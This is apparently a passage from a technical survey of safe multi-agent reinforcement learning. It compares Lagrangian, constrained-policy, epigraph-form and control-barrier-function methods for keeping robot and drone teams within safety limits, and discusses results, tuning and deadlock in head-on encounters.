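A cost budget can help with the standstill problem. In the earlier illustration, a fixed penalty made standing still the better choice for any agent with less than an 8% chance of arriving. If the budget covers the trip's expected collisions, the multiplier λ can fall to zero, and moving is then better than standing still, however small the chance of arrival. λ falls faster with a larger budget, because a motionless team has a cost of 0 and each update therefore lowers λ by ηd. Suppose η is 0.001 and early collisions have pushed λ up to 1. With a budget of 25, λ returns to zero after 40 updates, and with a budget of 0.2 it takes 5,000. With a budget of zero it never falls, as the drones in the next section illustrate. Reaching λ = 0 only removes the team's reason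 to stand still, so if the reward is sparse, the team still has to find the goal by accident.

### Updating one agent at a time

Gu and colleagues proposed two algorithms. Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) keeps no running multiplier and instead solves a small constrained problem at every update. One iteration works as follows:

1. The team acts with its current policies and records what happens.
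2. A central critic estimates the advantage of the team's actions, meaning how much more reward they bring than the policy's average in the same state. A separate critic for each agent does the same for its costs.
3. The algorithm puts the agents in random order.
4. For the agent whose turn it is, the algorithm looks for the policy change that promises the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within budget and the new policy close to the old one.
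5. It shrinks this change until the recorded data show a gain in reward and a cost within budget. If it finds no such change, it takes a step that only lowers the cost.
6. It reweights the recorded advantages to reflect the agent's new policy and moves on to the next agent.

In step 4, let Δ be the change in the parameters of the agent's neural network. The algorithm maximises g·Δ subject to

e + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

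Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and e is the current cost minus the budget. The matrix H measures how quickly the action probabilities change, and δ caps that change, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.

Updating policies one agent at a time prevents agents from spoiling each other's improvements. Suppose two robots block each other in a corridor, and each would do better to step to the north side if the other stayed put. If both policies change at once, the robots block each other again on the north side. If the robots update in turn, the second update accounts for the first robot's new behaviour. This works because the advantage of a joint action equals the advantage of the first agent's action, plus the advantage of the second agent's action given the first, and so on. Each agent also has its own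 network, so a front leg and a back leg can learn different policies, whereas Jiang and colleagues' trains all shared one network.

MAPPO-Lagrangian, named after the multi-agent version of PPO (MAPPO), also has agents take turns in random order, but it uses a multiplier, λ. It subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and improves the agent's policy with PPO, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, here 20%. In the experiments, each turn had five of these steps, each followed by an adjustment of λ. The published pseudocode resets λ to zero at the start of every turn, so its value doesn't carry over from earlier iterations as it does in the textbook update. The method needs less computation than MACPO because it doesn't use H, but, as *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, it doesn't guarantee hard constraints.

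### Guarantees for exact updates

Gu and colleagues prove that the return never falls from one iteration to the next and that every agent stays within budget throughout. The theorem applies to an idealised procedure that knows the exact advantage of every action in every state. Its proof also needs a team that starts within its budgets, and it permits only tiny changes. For the first agent in the order, the KL divergence between old and new policy may not exceed

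(d − C) / ν, where ν = 4γA / (1 − γ)²,

in any state. C and d are the cost and budget of any other agent, and A is the size of that agent's largest cost advantage. With γ at 0.99, ν is 39,600 times A. If A is 1 and the other agents are each 1 below budget, the limit is about 0.000025. In the MuJoCo experiments, MACPO used a limit of 0.0065, and only on the average over states. The exact procedure can even freeze a team. If one agent is exactly at its budget, the agents ahead of it in the order may not change at all.

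The practical algorithms use samples and approximations. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) points out that MACPO's practical updates therefore don't guarantee that every run meets the constraint, and that MAPPO-style Lagrangian updates don't inherit the theoretical guarantees either. The theorem also doesn't guarantee liveness, because a team that never moves has a return that never falls and, in most of these tasks, a cost of zero.

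*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that covers exploration. With its Lagrangian method, the reward lost through learning and the total excess cost both grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, so their averages per episode tend to zero. But the proof covers only two opponents with finitely many states, neither of which can affect the other's movements. It also lets episodes under the cost budget offset episodes over it.

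### Legs and joints as team members

To test their algorithms, Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which adds hazards to robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In the task "2x4 Ant", two agents each control four joints of a four-legged robot that runs along a corridor. Each step adds 1 to the cost if the robot is less than 1.8 metres from a wall or has toppled over. In the HalfCheetah tasks, a two-legged robot shares its corridor with moving bombs, and each step within nine metres of a bomb adds 1 to the cost. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the cost budgets were 0.2 for Ant and 5 for HalfCheetah. The researchers also built tasks with robot arms.

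In these 2021 experiments, both algorithms started with unsafe policies and soon brought the costs close to zero. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it also earned more than unconstrained MAPPO. HAPPO, which also updates agents in turn but does not constrain costs, earned the highest reward on every task and exceeded the cost limits.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a larger set of tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. In its velocity tasks, robots get more reward for moving faster but must keep to a speed limit. According to the documentation page *Safe Multi-Agent*, the developers set these limits by experiment for eight typical ways of dividing a robot among agents. In goal tasks, robots travel to a series of targets while avoiding hazards. The collection also includes a warehouse task for a heterogeneous team.

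The running tasks have dense rewards because any forward movement earns a reward immediately. A robot that stands still obeys every speed limit but forgoes the reward that even clumsy movement would earn. The agents also share one body, so they can't block each other in a doorway or arrive at different times. Good results on these tasks show that a team can learn to move fast within a limit, but they are weak evidence about separate robots that earn a reward only on arrival.

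### Accidents that an average can hide

Suppose a team has a cost budget of 25 per episode. It has no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of 500 in the other 5%, so its average is exactly 25 and it is within budget. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaces this average with the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst share ω of outcomes. With ω at 0.1, half of the episodes counted have a cost of 500 and half have none, so the result is 250, ten times the budget. With ω at 1, the measure is the ordinary average, and smaller values make it stricter.

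WCMASAC, the algorithm Liu and colleagues propose, has a critic that estimates the whole distribution of future costs. The agents update in turn, and each receives an entropy bonus for keeping its choice of actions random. Liu and colleagues added the bonus because they think MACPO's cautious updates restrict exploration. They argue that when safety signals are rare, a team can settle early on a policy that is safe but achieves little.

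On six velocity tasks, WCMASAC earned more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian and stayed within the cost limit. MACPO exceeded the limit on five of the tasks, and MAPPO-Lagrangian occasionally exceeded it on three. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that limits only the average cost, and it too stayed within the limit on all six tasks and earned more reward than both older methods. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from the underlying learning algorithm, including the entropy bonus. The tail constraint lowered costs somewhat further on most tasks. The published costs are averages per episode, so they can't show how well the method limits costs in the worst episodes, which was its purpose. Lowering ω reduced costs and tended to reduce rewards too.

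Liu and colleagues prove that the return never falls and the constraints hold, but again only for exact updates. They also assume that the team's riskiest joint action combines each agent's individually riskiest action. This is plausible for legs that push too hard, but false for two robots that collide in a corridor if they pick the same side, because neither side is riskier in itself.

### Safe teams that achieve little

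Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, trained several methods for three million steps on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25. The table shows final return and, after the slash, final cost per episode:

| Task | HAPPO (no constraint) | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Co2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 2,878 / 532 | 657 / 0.5 | 1,882 / 1.1 | 2,018 / 15.2 |
| HalfCheetah, 6 agents | 3,249 / 740 | 1,159 / 25.3 | 1,754 / 2.2 | 1,829 / 8.9 |
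| Ant, 2 agents | 2,041 / 428 | 378 / 0.5 | 1,038 / 1.4 | 1,330 / 13.8 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 1,966 / 445 | 459 / 1.5 | 1,253 / 1.5 | 1,308 / 11.3 |

MACPO's final return was 19% to 36% of the unconstrained return. MAPPO-Lagrangian did better, but it used less than a tenth of its cost budget, so it was probably more cautious than the budget required. Slow learning, as well as caution, may explain MACPO's low returns. On the easiest goal task, where no method ever incurred a cost, MACPO still learned slowly and reached a return of only 0.14, compared with 10 for HAPPO.

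Patel and Truong's own method, Co2PO, adds communication to a Lagrangian version of PPO. Each agent has a predictor that estimates the probability of a costly event within the next eight steps. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the agent posts a message on a shared blackboard. The message contains a summary of the agent's state, a list of numbers representing its intention, a signal for how far it will yield, and the predicted risk. Every agent reads up to three messages from others before it acts. A small penalty for posting and an adjustable threshold keep messages rare, with a target of 5% of steps. The messages are meant to help agents avoid a conflict before it produces a cost, whereas a Lagrange multiplier reacts only afterwards.

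On the four running tasks, the best policy within budget earned 6.5% to 7.9% more with Co2PO than with MAPPO-Lagrangian. When Patel and Truong removed the blackboard, this advantage disappeared on the two tasks they checked. Co2PO was much less safe during training, though. Its average cost peaked at between 126 and 154, five to six times the budget, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's never went above 4. Co2PO also exceeded the budget in 29% to 45% of evaluation episodes, a figure that apparently includes tests from early in training.

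The gains came from robots whose legs exchanged messages. On the two harder goal tasks, where robots share a floor with hazards and yielding should matter more, no method got within budget. On the first, Co2PO had a return of 2.6 and a cost of 79, while HAPPO, which uses no constraint or messages, had a higher return, 8.8, and a lower cost, 47. All these tasks give a reward at every step, and the hazard predictor needs frequent cost signals to learn.

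### Rovers with a sparse reward

*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) uses a rover task like the one described earlier, with a truly sparse reward. Two to four rovers, depending on the version, must observe a point of interest together within an 80-step episode. Collisions incur costs immediately. In two other tasks, where three agents face an adversary, the researchers saw agents trained with a constrained MAPPO stand still early on to avoid collisions and then fail the task.

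The E2C method adds an exploration bonus. For the rovers, the bonus depends on visit counts within the episode. In tasks with more detailed observations, it depends on how much an observation differs from the most similar earlier ones. With 6 to 10 rovers, E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO at half the cost.

Aydeniz and colleagues argue against the kind of entropy bonus that WCMASAC uses, because random actions make it harder to obey a strict limit. They tested this with six rovers, two to each point, and a cost budget of 2. Constrained MAPPO with an entropy bonus did worst, and its multipliers kept growing because the team never met the limit. Without any bonus, the team had slightly fewer collisions than with E2C but earned far less reward. Aydeniz and Liu's groups may disagree because their tasks differ. A random swerve next to another rover can cause a collision,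 while a robot's average speed hardly changes if one leg twitches.

The rover results don't isolate the effect of novelty, however. The researchers multiplied the novelty bonus by the value of the points of interest, so it also indicated where the reward was. The rovers probably learned much of their behavior from the bonus, because with the published discount factor of 0.9, a reward at the end of the episode is discounted to about 0.0002 of its value at the start. They learned from a fairly dense signal even though the task had a sparse reward.

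Aydeniz and colleagues also compared individual budgets with a team budget. With individual budgets, each agent has its own multiplier and a cost critic that uses local information. With a team budget, the agents share one multiplier and a critic that uses everyone's information. For a fair comparison, they divided the team budget equally among the agents, so a budget of 20 for six rovers gives each about 3.3. Suppose one rover in a crowded spot has eight collisions and the other five have two each. The total of 18 is within the team budget, but the busy rover is far over its individual budget. A team budget lets agents with dangerous jobs use what their teammates don't need, which should matter most in heterogeneous teams.

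The team budget led to higher rewards in the rover tasks with more agents, including the hardest, which had ten rovers and required four at each point. It made less difference in the tasks with an adversary. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account, reports two tasks of this type. Both versions of E2C beat the constrained baseline, and the team version did better than the other in one of the two tasks. A critic for the whole team becomes harder to train as the team grows, because it has to cover every combination of the agents' observations and actions.

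### Sharing the blame for a violation

With a team budget, the algorithm also has to determine whose behaviour should change after a violation. Zheng and colleagues describe three robots that push a package towards an obstacle. One of them should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If the algorithm attributes the violation equally to all three, they receive conflicting corrections and deadlock.

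Their method, SafeDiSTL, divides each cost according to how strongly each robot's action affected the violation. It calculates this by differentiating through the simulated physics, so it needs a simulator that allows this or many extra simulation runs. The total cost stays the same, and so does the rule for the multiplier. With one obstacle, the results were:

| Method | Reached the goal | Kept clear of the obstacle | Both |
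|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no constraint) | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL with equal blame | 0.5% | 74.4% | 0.2% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

When the robots shared blame equally, the package usually stayed clear of the obstacle but almost never arrived. Changing only how the blame was divided raised arrivals from 0.5% to 42.2% and made the team slightly safer. Keeping blame equal but using a different rule to adjust the multiplier raised arrivals to only 8.4%. With three obstacles, even SafeDiSTL got the package to the goal while staying clear of the obstacles in only 3.5% of episodes, although it received a dense reward for all progress towards the goal.

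Equal blame had different effects in two other tasks. In one, four robots had to stay within radio range of each other while passing through two gaps, and 54% of the equal-blame teams arrived but only 3% stayed connected. SafeDiSTL's teams arrived 72% of the time, compared with 51% for unconstrained MAPPO. The constraint may have helped them arrive, since robots that stayed close together bumped into fewer obstacles. In the other, a traffic task, six agents controlled the flow of vehicles into a shared city centre. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO and almost eliminated overcrowding, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian completed 48% and 43% as many. But SafeDiSTL with equal blame completed 79% as many, with nearly as little overcrowding. All six agents affect the centre in much the same way, so equal blame was probably close to correct.

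## Drones in a corridor with no violations allowed

A budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode may suit a robot that can occasionally brush past a hazard, but a designer may prefer a budget of zero for drones that break on contact. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on single agents, argues that a positive budget confuses the safety requirement with tuning. Tasks differ greatly in how many violations an agent needs before it makes progress, so the choice of a positive budget is arbitrary. A budget of zero means that violations have probability zero, because safety costs cannot be negative and their average must be zero. The constraint then amounts to a safety property in the strict sense.

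In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) started from the requirement that no violations are allowed. They trained simulated teams with an algorithm called Def-MARL and then flew the policies on small quadcopters. In their main example, three drones must get through a corridor too narrow for two of them side by side. Def-MARL minimises a task cost, such as the distance to the goals, instead of maximising a reward. It handles violations separately from this cost.

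### Why the multiplier can only grow

With a budget of zero, the update for the Lagrange multiplier becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + ηC(π)).

Since C is never negative, λ rises whenever there are violations and never falls. A team that has learned to fly safely therefore keeps the multiplier it built up early in training. For example, suppose C averages 50 over the first 200 updates and η is 0.003. λ then grows by 30 and stays at that level even if no drone ever violates the constraint again.

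A large multiplier destabilises training because the safety part of each policy update is proportional to λ. One late violation can then undo much of what the policy has learned. Dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ keeps the updates small, but So and Fan (2023) point out in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it also shrinks the task part. When λ is 30, the task part falls to 1/31 of its original size, about 3%, and the agents learn very little about their goals.

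Updating the multiplier more carefully doesn't solve this. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that multipliers oscillate and overshoot, and damped the oscillation by making the multiplier also respond to the current violation and its rate of change. When So and Fan tried this with a budget of zero, the multiplier only rose, and the extra terms changed only how fast it did so.

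Zhang and colleagues observed the same with teams. In one task they tried three step sizes for the multiplier λ, which kept rising without settling. The smallest step size led to an unsafe policy, and the two larger ones led to unstable training and a much higher task cost. They also noticed that the official code for MAPPO-Lagrangian uses a step size of only 10⁻⁷. At that rate λ hardly moves from its initial value, so it acts much like a fixed penalty weight.

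Positive budgets avoid the one-way growth but still need tuning. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,480 training runs with single robots on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The best multiplier depended strongly on the task, and neither the ordinary update nor Stooke and colleagues' version was consistently better. The budget also had a large effect. In one navigation task, lowering it from 25 to 10 reduced the return under the ordinary update from 22.8 to 6.6. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies another source of instability. For a fixed policy, the optimal multiplier is zero while the cost is below the budget and jumps to its maximum once the cost exceeds it. The paper smooths this jump with an extra quadratic term.

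### A limit on the task cost

Def-MARL has no multiplier. It introduces a number z, an upper limit on the task cost, and looks for the smallest z for which some policy π satisfies

max{ h(π), L(π) − z } ≤ 0.

L(π) is the total task cost, and h(π) is the worst safety value of any agent at any moment of the run, which is positive if there is a violation. The inequality therefore holds only if no agent violates the constraint and L(π) is at most z. The region on and above a function's graph is called its epigraph, and the method is named after it because z must lie on or above L(π).

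Training doesn't yet look for the smallest z. It prepares a policy for every z in a chosen range:

1. The algorithm picks a random starting position and a random z, which the policy receives as an additional input.
2. The team acts. After every step the algorithm subtracts that step's task cost from z, so z is always the amount the team may still spend.
3. One network learns to predict the remaining task cost from the full state. Another learns to predict each agent's worst future safety value from that agent's own observations.
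4. PPO changes the policy to reduce whichever is larger, the predicted violation or the predicted excess over z.

The following table compares three ways of dealing with the corridor, using invented numbers. The last three columns give the larger of h and L − z. For each z, the policy should choose the option with the lowest number in that column.

| Plan | h | L | z = 0.1 | z = 0.8 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
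| Stay put | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Go through one by one | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Rush in together | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If z is too small, rushing in has the lowest value. When z is 0.8, the team goes through one by one. When z is 3, staying put is as good as going through, because both are safe and have costs below the limit. Liveness therefore depends on choosing the smallest z that is still safe.

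Unlike λ, which is a multiplier, z is subtracted, so a large z doesn't magnify the updates. Choosing z at random probably also helps keep the agents from standing still. There are always some episodes with a small z, and in these the algorithm works on the task however often the agents collide. One network serves all values of z, so what it learns about moving in those episodes can carry over to the cautious ones.

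So and Fan tested the idea in 2023 on a single simulated F-16 fighter jet. The jet had to reach an altitude between 50 and 150 feet and stay there, without hitting the ground or leaving a 400-foot-wide flight corridor. The last column shows how often it was at the right altitude for the final 50 steps.

| Method | Safe | Held the altitude |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0% | 91.7% |
| Penalty weight 1 | 65.7% | 74.2% |
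| Penalty weight 10 | 0% | 9.2% |
| Lagrangian, budget of zero | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| Epigraph form, z = 0 | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Epigraph form, z = 1.8 | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| Epigraph form, smallest safe z | 82.3% | 84.3% |

Increasing the penalty weight tenfold made the jet both less safe and less successful, probably because very large penalties disrupt training. The Lagrangian method and the epigraph form with a large z both kept the jet safe but did not get it to its altitude. Some random starting positions may have made a violation unavoidable, so perhaps no method could have been safe in every run.

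### How each drone finds its own limit

In flight, somebody has to choose z. The network that predicts the task cost needs the full state, which no single drone knows. Zhang and colleagues prove that the drones can manage without it. Each drone i searches for the smallest zᵢ at which the policy is safe for itself:

zᵢ = the smallest z with Vᵢ(oᵢ, z) ≤ 0.

Here oᵢ is the drone's own observation, which includes what its neighbours transmit, and Vᵢ is its predicted worst safety value from now on. The drone repeats this one-dimensional search at every step. The drones then compare results, and all adopt the largest zᵢ. According to the theorem, this leads to the same policy a central computer would have chosen, provided that the policies and predictions are optimal and that different values of z lead to different task costs.

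The drone in the tightest spot usually needs the largest z, and when the others adopt it, they accept slower progress too. Comparing z values made little difference in practice. Zhang and colleagues switched the comparison off for their main experiments, and 97.9% to 99.0% of agents stayed safe across six tasks, compared with 96.9% to 99.0% when it was on.

This is an unusual form of centralised training with decentralised execution, because each drone keeps the half of the critic that predicts safety and uses it in flight.

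### One gap and three agents

In the simulated corridor task, three agents start on one side of the gap and three goals lie on the other. No agent is assigned a particular goal. An episode lasts 128 steps, or just under four seconds of simulated time. At each step, the task cost is mainly the distance from each goal to the nearest agent.

Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with fixed penalty weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, and with MAPPO-Lagrangian using an initial λ of 1 or 5. With a weight of 0.02 or an initial λ of 1, the team left one agent behind. With a weight of 0.5 or an initial λ of 5, the agents focused only on safety and ignored the goals. Def-MARL's team covered all three goals.

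The heavier penalty weights probably made the agents give up on the gap before they had learned to cross it, as in the standstill calculation at the beginning. Zhang and colleagues write that the penalties changed which policy was best, though they qualify this with "partly" in their caption. It can't be the whole explanation, because a team that covers all the goals without a violation incurs no penalty, and so no weight can make it worse than a team that safely stays behind.

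The task cost also has a flaw that could explain why an agent stayed behind. Once the first agent is through the gap, it is the nearest to all three goals. The other two can then move towards the gap without changing the task cost, until one of them gets closer to some goal than the first agent is. The cost gives a signal at every step, but for the agents in the rear it is as uninformative as a sparse reward. This situation resembles the bottlenecks that Molinghen and Lenaerts described, which agents must pass without any immediate incentive.

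The pattern held across eight tasks, six with small disc-shaped agents and two with running robots from Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo. The low settings generally kept the task cost down but led to frequent violations, while the high settings were safe but had a high task cost. No setting did well on all eight tasks. Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious of these methods, with a much lower task cost.

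Even so, it did not achieve zero violations. In the corridor, 97.9% of agents stayed safe, so about six of the 288 agents in the test were unsafe. That rate is per agent, and between about 2% and 6% of episodes contained a violation, depending on how many unsafe agents were in the same episode.

### The same corridor with real drones

In hardware trials with Crazyflie quadcopters, Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with model predictive control, a standard method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the drones' motion. A trial succeeded if the drones covered all the goals and none came too close to an obstacle or another drone. They ran 16 trials of each method with three drones.

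| Method | Goals assigned in advance | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | No | 100% |
| Central planner | No | 0% |
| Central planner | Yes | 87.5% |
| Separate planner for each drone | Yes | 62.5% |

The central planner without assigned goals always failed. It typically sent only the drone closest to the goals and left the others behind, although it used the same task cost as Def-MARL and had no penalty weight to tune. This supports the idea that the task cost itself can lead to drones being left behind. Assigning the goals removed most of the problem, but a drone still sometimes got stuck behind the corridor.

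The separate planners assumed that the other drones would keep their current velocity. When this was wrong, drones entered each other's safety radius without colliding. The planning problem then had no solution and the drones never reached their goals, so the safety failure also caused a liveness failure.

With Def-MARL, the drones learned to cross one at a time. Seven drones in the same space also succeeded in all nine trials. In another task, two drones had to keep a moving third drone in view without getting too close to it. They learned to wait on either side of the obstacles and take turns watching. On average, they lost sight of it for 85.5 time steps, compared with 206 for the central planner and 251 for the separate planners.

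These samples are small. A method with a true success rate of 83% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 16 trials, so Def-MARL's advantage over the planner that succeeded in 14 (87.5%) could be luck. Its advantage over the other two planners is too large to be luck. Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL only with planners in these flights, because it had already beaten the other learned policies in simulation.

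### The safety margin as a tuning knob

The drones rely on a neural network's prediction of safety, and the prediction can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore built in a margin. They defined the safety value so that it is at least 0.5 during a violation and at most −0.5 otherwise. In flight, a drone doesn't accept just any prediction below zero but requires

Vᵢ(oᵢ, z) ≤ −ξ,

where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. They measured its effect in a task in which three agents spread out along a line:

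| Margin ξ | Agents that stayed safe | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |

The margin trades task performance for safety, as a penalty weight does, but much more gradually. Moving it across its whole range raised the task cost by about a quarter, whereas in the corridor, raising the penalty weight from 0.02 to 0.5 took the team from leaving one agent behind to pursuing no goals at all. The margin also has a natural upper limit, while nobody knows in advance what counts as a large penalty weight. Because the margin is applied only at run time, an operator can change it without retraining the team. However, the measurements come from a single task, and the task cost varied so much between runs that the exact size of its rise is uncertain.

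A second setting is the top of the range from which training draws z. Zhang and colleagues set it to the cost of a team that never arrives, calculated from the size of the area and the length of an episode. For the running robots, they trained a team without constraints and doubled the highest cost that occurred. In the task they checked, lowering or raising the value by half changed little. Doubling it raised the task cost from 0.162 to 0.228, and cutting it to a quarter lowered the safety rate from 99.0% to 93.8%. Def-MARL's "constant hyperparameters" are therefore constant apart from this value, the length of training and the depth of one network, which is still far less tuning than the penalty weights needed.

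Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* that choosing z at random adds noise to training and that searching for z at every step takes too long. Their method calculates a suitable z during training and produces a policy that doesn't need z as an input. In their simulations, which included a corridor, it did better than Def-MARL's method, which they had adapted to irregular time steps and which often got stuck. When they deliberately set z too small, violations rose sharply, and when they set it too large, the task cost went up, much as with the jet.

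Their objection about speed seems less serious, as Zhang and colleagues' laptop ran the calculations for the drones 50 times a second. Removing z from the policy also has a drawback, because an operator can no longer make the team more cautious after training. Early in Wang and colleagues' training, while the agents often violated constraints, the calculated z stayed at its maximum and the algorithm worked only on safety. The agents still learned the task later, but they had a dense reward for getting closer to their targets.

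### Larger, noisier and less uniform teams

Each drone looks only at its neighbourhood, so a trained policy can control a larger team. Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents to reach assigned goals and tested the policy with up to 512, at the same density. The share of safe agents hardly changed:

| Agents | Stayed safe | Unsafe agents per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.8% | 0.06 |
| 128 | 99.6% | 0.5 |
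| 512 | 99.5% | 2.6 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. With 512 agents, an average episode has two or three unsafe ones, which is a poor result if no violations are allowed. Letting the agents compare their values of z raised the safety rate for 512 agents to 99.9%, or about one unsafe agent in every two episodes. It is less clear how well the large teams did their task, because Zhang and colleagues report negative task costs for them, but their formula for this task cannot produce a negative number. Training didn't go beyond 16 agents, because the centralised part ran out of graphics memory.

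Safety is guaranteed only for optimal policies and predictions, which no trained network provides. The theory also leaves out noise, disturbances and communication delays. The hardware trials included the noise of real flight, but one laptop did the computing for all the drones and simulated decentralised execution by giving each policy only local information. Wang and colleagues tested their own variant with random disturbances. Mild disturbances had little effect, while stronger ones made training unstable or led to policies that failed.

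Zhang and colleagues assume identical agents. The running robots' joints differ, but they treated them as identical by adding a label to each agent's state. In principle the method could also handle a drone that must stay further from people than its teammates must, because each agent has its own safety function. But all agents share one z, and the drone with the strictest rule would often need the largest z. Its teammates would then have to fly with a looser limit on the task cost than they need, and the jet's results with z at 1.8 show how much a loose limit can reduce progress.

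Sparse rewards remain the largest gap in the evidence. Apart from the weak spot in the corridor, the task costs in these experiments give the agents feedback at nearly every step on whether they are getting closer. Suppose the task cost were 1 for every step until the whole team had arrived. Every policy would then have the same L until one succeeded. With a small z, the algorithm would have nothing to improve, and with a large z, it would favour any safe behaviour, including standing still. The epigraph form prevents safety from drowning out the task's signal, but it cannot create a signal when the task cost provides none.

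## Robots that meet head-on and stop for good

In simulation, a few of Def-MARL's agents were still unsafe after training. A designer who wants a firmer guarantee can handle safety with a separate filter, which in robotics often uses a control barrier function. The filter is guaranteed to keep robots apart as long as they move as the model predicts, but it may leave two robots that meet head-on standing still forever.

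### The nearest safe control

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state, zero or more if the state is safe and less than zero if it isn't. For two robots at positions p₁ and p₂ that must stay at least a distance D apart, a simple choice is

h = ‖p₁ − p₂‖² − D².

The filter allows only controls that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses (here it has nothing to do with discounting). While the robots are far apart, h is large and they may approach each other quickly. The permitted rate shrinks along with h and reaches zero when h does. Even at the fastest permitted approach, h decays as h(0)e^(−γt), which never becomes negative.

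Many controls usually satisfy this condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the robot was going to do:

minimise ‖u − û‖² subject to the barrier condition.

Here û is the desired control, for example "drive straight towards the goal", and u is the control the robot carries out. This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, and computers solve small ones in milliseconds. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) point out in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* that only safety is a hard constraint here, so the filter prevents even the slightest violation, however much progress is lost.

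### Two robots on a line

Suppose robot 1 is on the left and wants to drive right at speed v, while robot 2 is on the right and wants to drive left at the same speed. If x is the distance between them and velocities to the right are positive, the barrier condition becomes

u₁ − u₂ ≤ γ(x² − D²) / 2x.

The left-hand side is the speed at which the gap closes. With D = 1 metre and γ = 1 per second, the robots may close at 0.75 metres per second when they are 2 metres apart, at about 0.1 when they are 1.1 metres apart, and not at all at 1 metre.

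Once they are at the safety distance, the program has to minimise

(u₁ − v)² + (u₂ + v)² subject to u₁ ≤ u₂.

The nearest permitted pair of velocities gives both robots the average of their desired velocities, which is zero. The desired velocities don't change while the robots stand still, so the program keeps returning the same answer. Either robot could safely reverse, so this is a deadlock and not a dead end. But the program never selects reversing, because it is further from the desired velocities than stopping.

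If the desired velocities are +2 and −1, both robots move right at the average, 0.5. The robot with the higher desired speed drives the other away from its goal. A monitor that looks for stationary robots would miss this problem.

The pushing may also end in a standstill. In Grover and colleagues' model, a robot's desired speed is proportional to its distance from its goal. Suppose that speed is 1 metre per second for every metre left, and robot 1 has 2 metres to go while robot 2 has 1. After the pair has moved half a metre to the right, both have 1.5 metres left. Their desired velocities, +1.5 and −1.5 metres per second, then cancel, and the robots stop.

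These calculations use one program for both robots, which requires a central solver. In Grover and colleagues' version, each robot solves its own program and may use half of the permitted closing speed. At the safety distance, robot 1 may not move right and robot 2 may not move left, so desired velocities of +2 and −1 both become zero immediately.

*Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019), an earlier version of the analysis, covers robots that control their acceleration and may have different acceleration limits. It divides the constraint in proportion to those limits, so the more agile robot does more of the braking. This helps robots with different limits as they approach each other, but two robots at rest at the safety distance have no braking left to share, and both stay where they are.

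### Deadlock as a balance of forces

Grover and colleagues prove that a head-on meeting always ends in deadlock if the robots and their goals lie on one line and each goal is beyond the other robot's starting point. The filter changes nothing at first, but then the constraint slows one robot, and later the other. The gap shrinks towards the safety distance and both robots come to rest short of their goals. This happens however strongly each robot is drawn to its goal, so giving the robots different settings doesn't prevent it. Three robots with equal settings also deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each has to cross to the opposite side.

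The mathematics of quadratic programs shows what holds the robots in place. The control that robot i carries out always has the form

uᵢ = ûᵢ + ½ Σⱼ μᵢⱼ (pᵢ − pⱼ), with μᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

The first term pulls the robot towards its goal, and each term in the sum pushes it directly away from another robot j. The μᵢⱼ are Lagrange multipliers, like those in constrained training, but the program recomputes them at every moment. A multiplier is zero unless the constraint between the two robots is binding. In a deadlock uᵢ is zero, so the pull and the pushes cancel.

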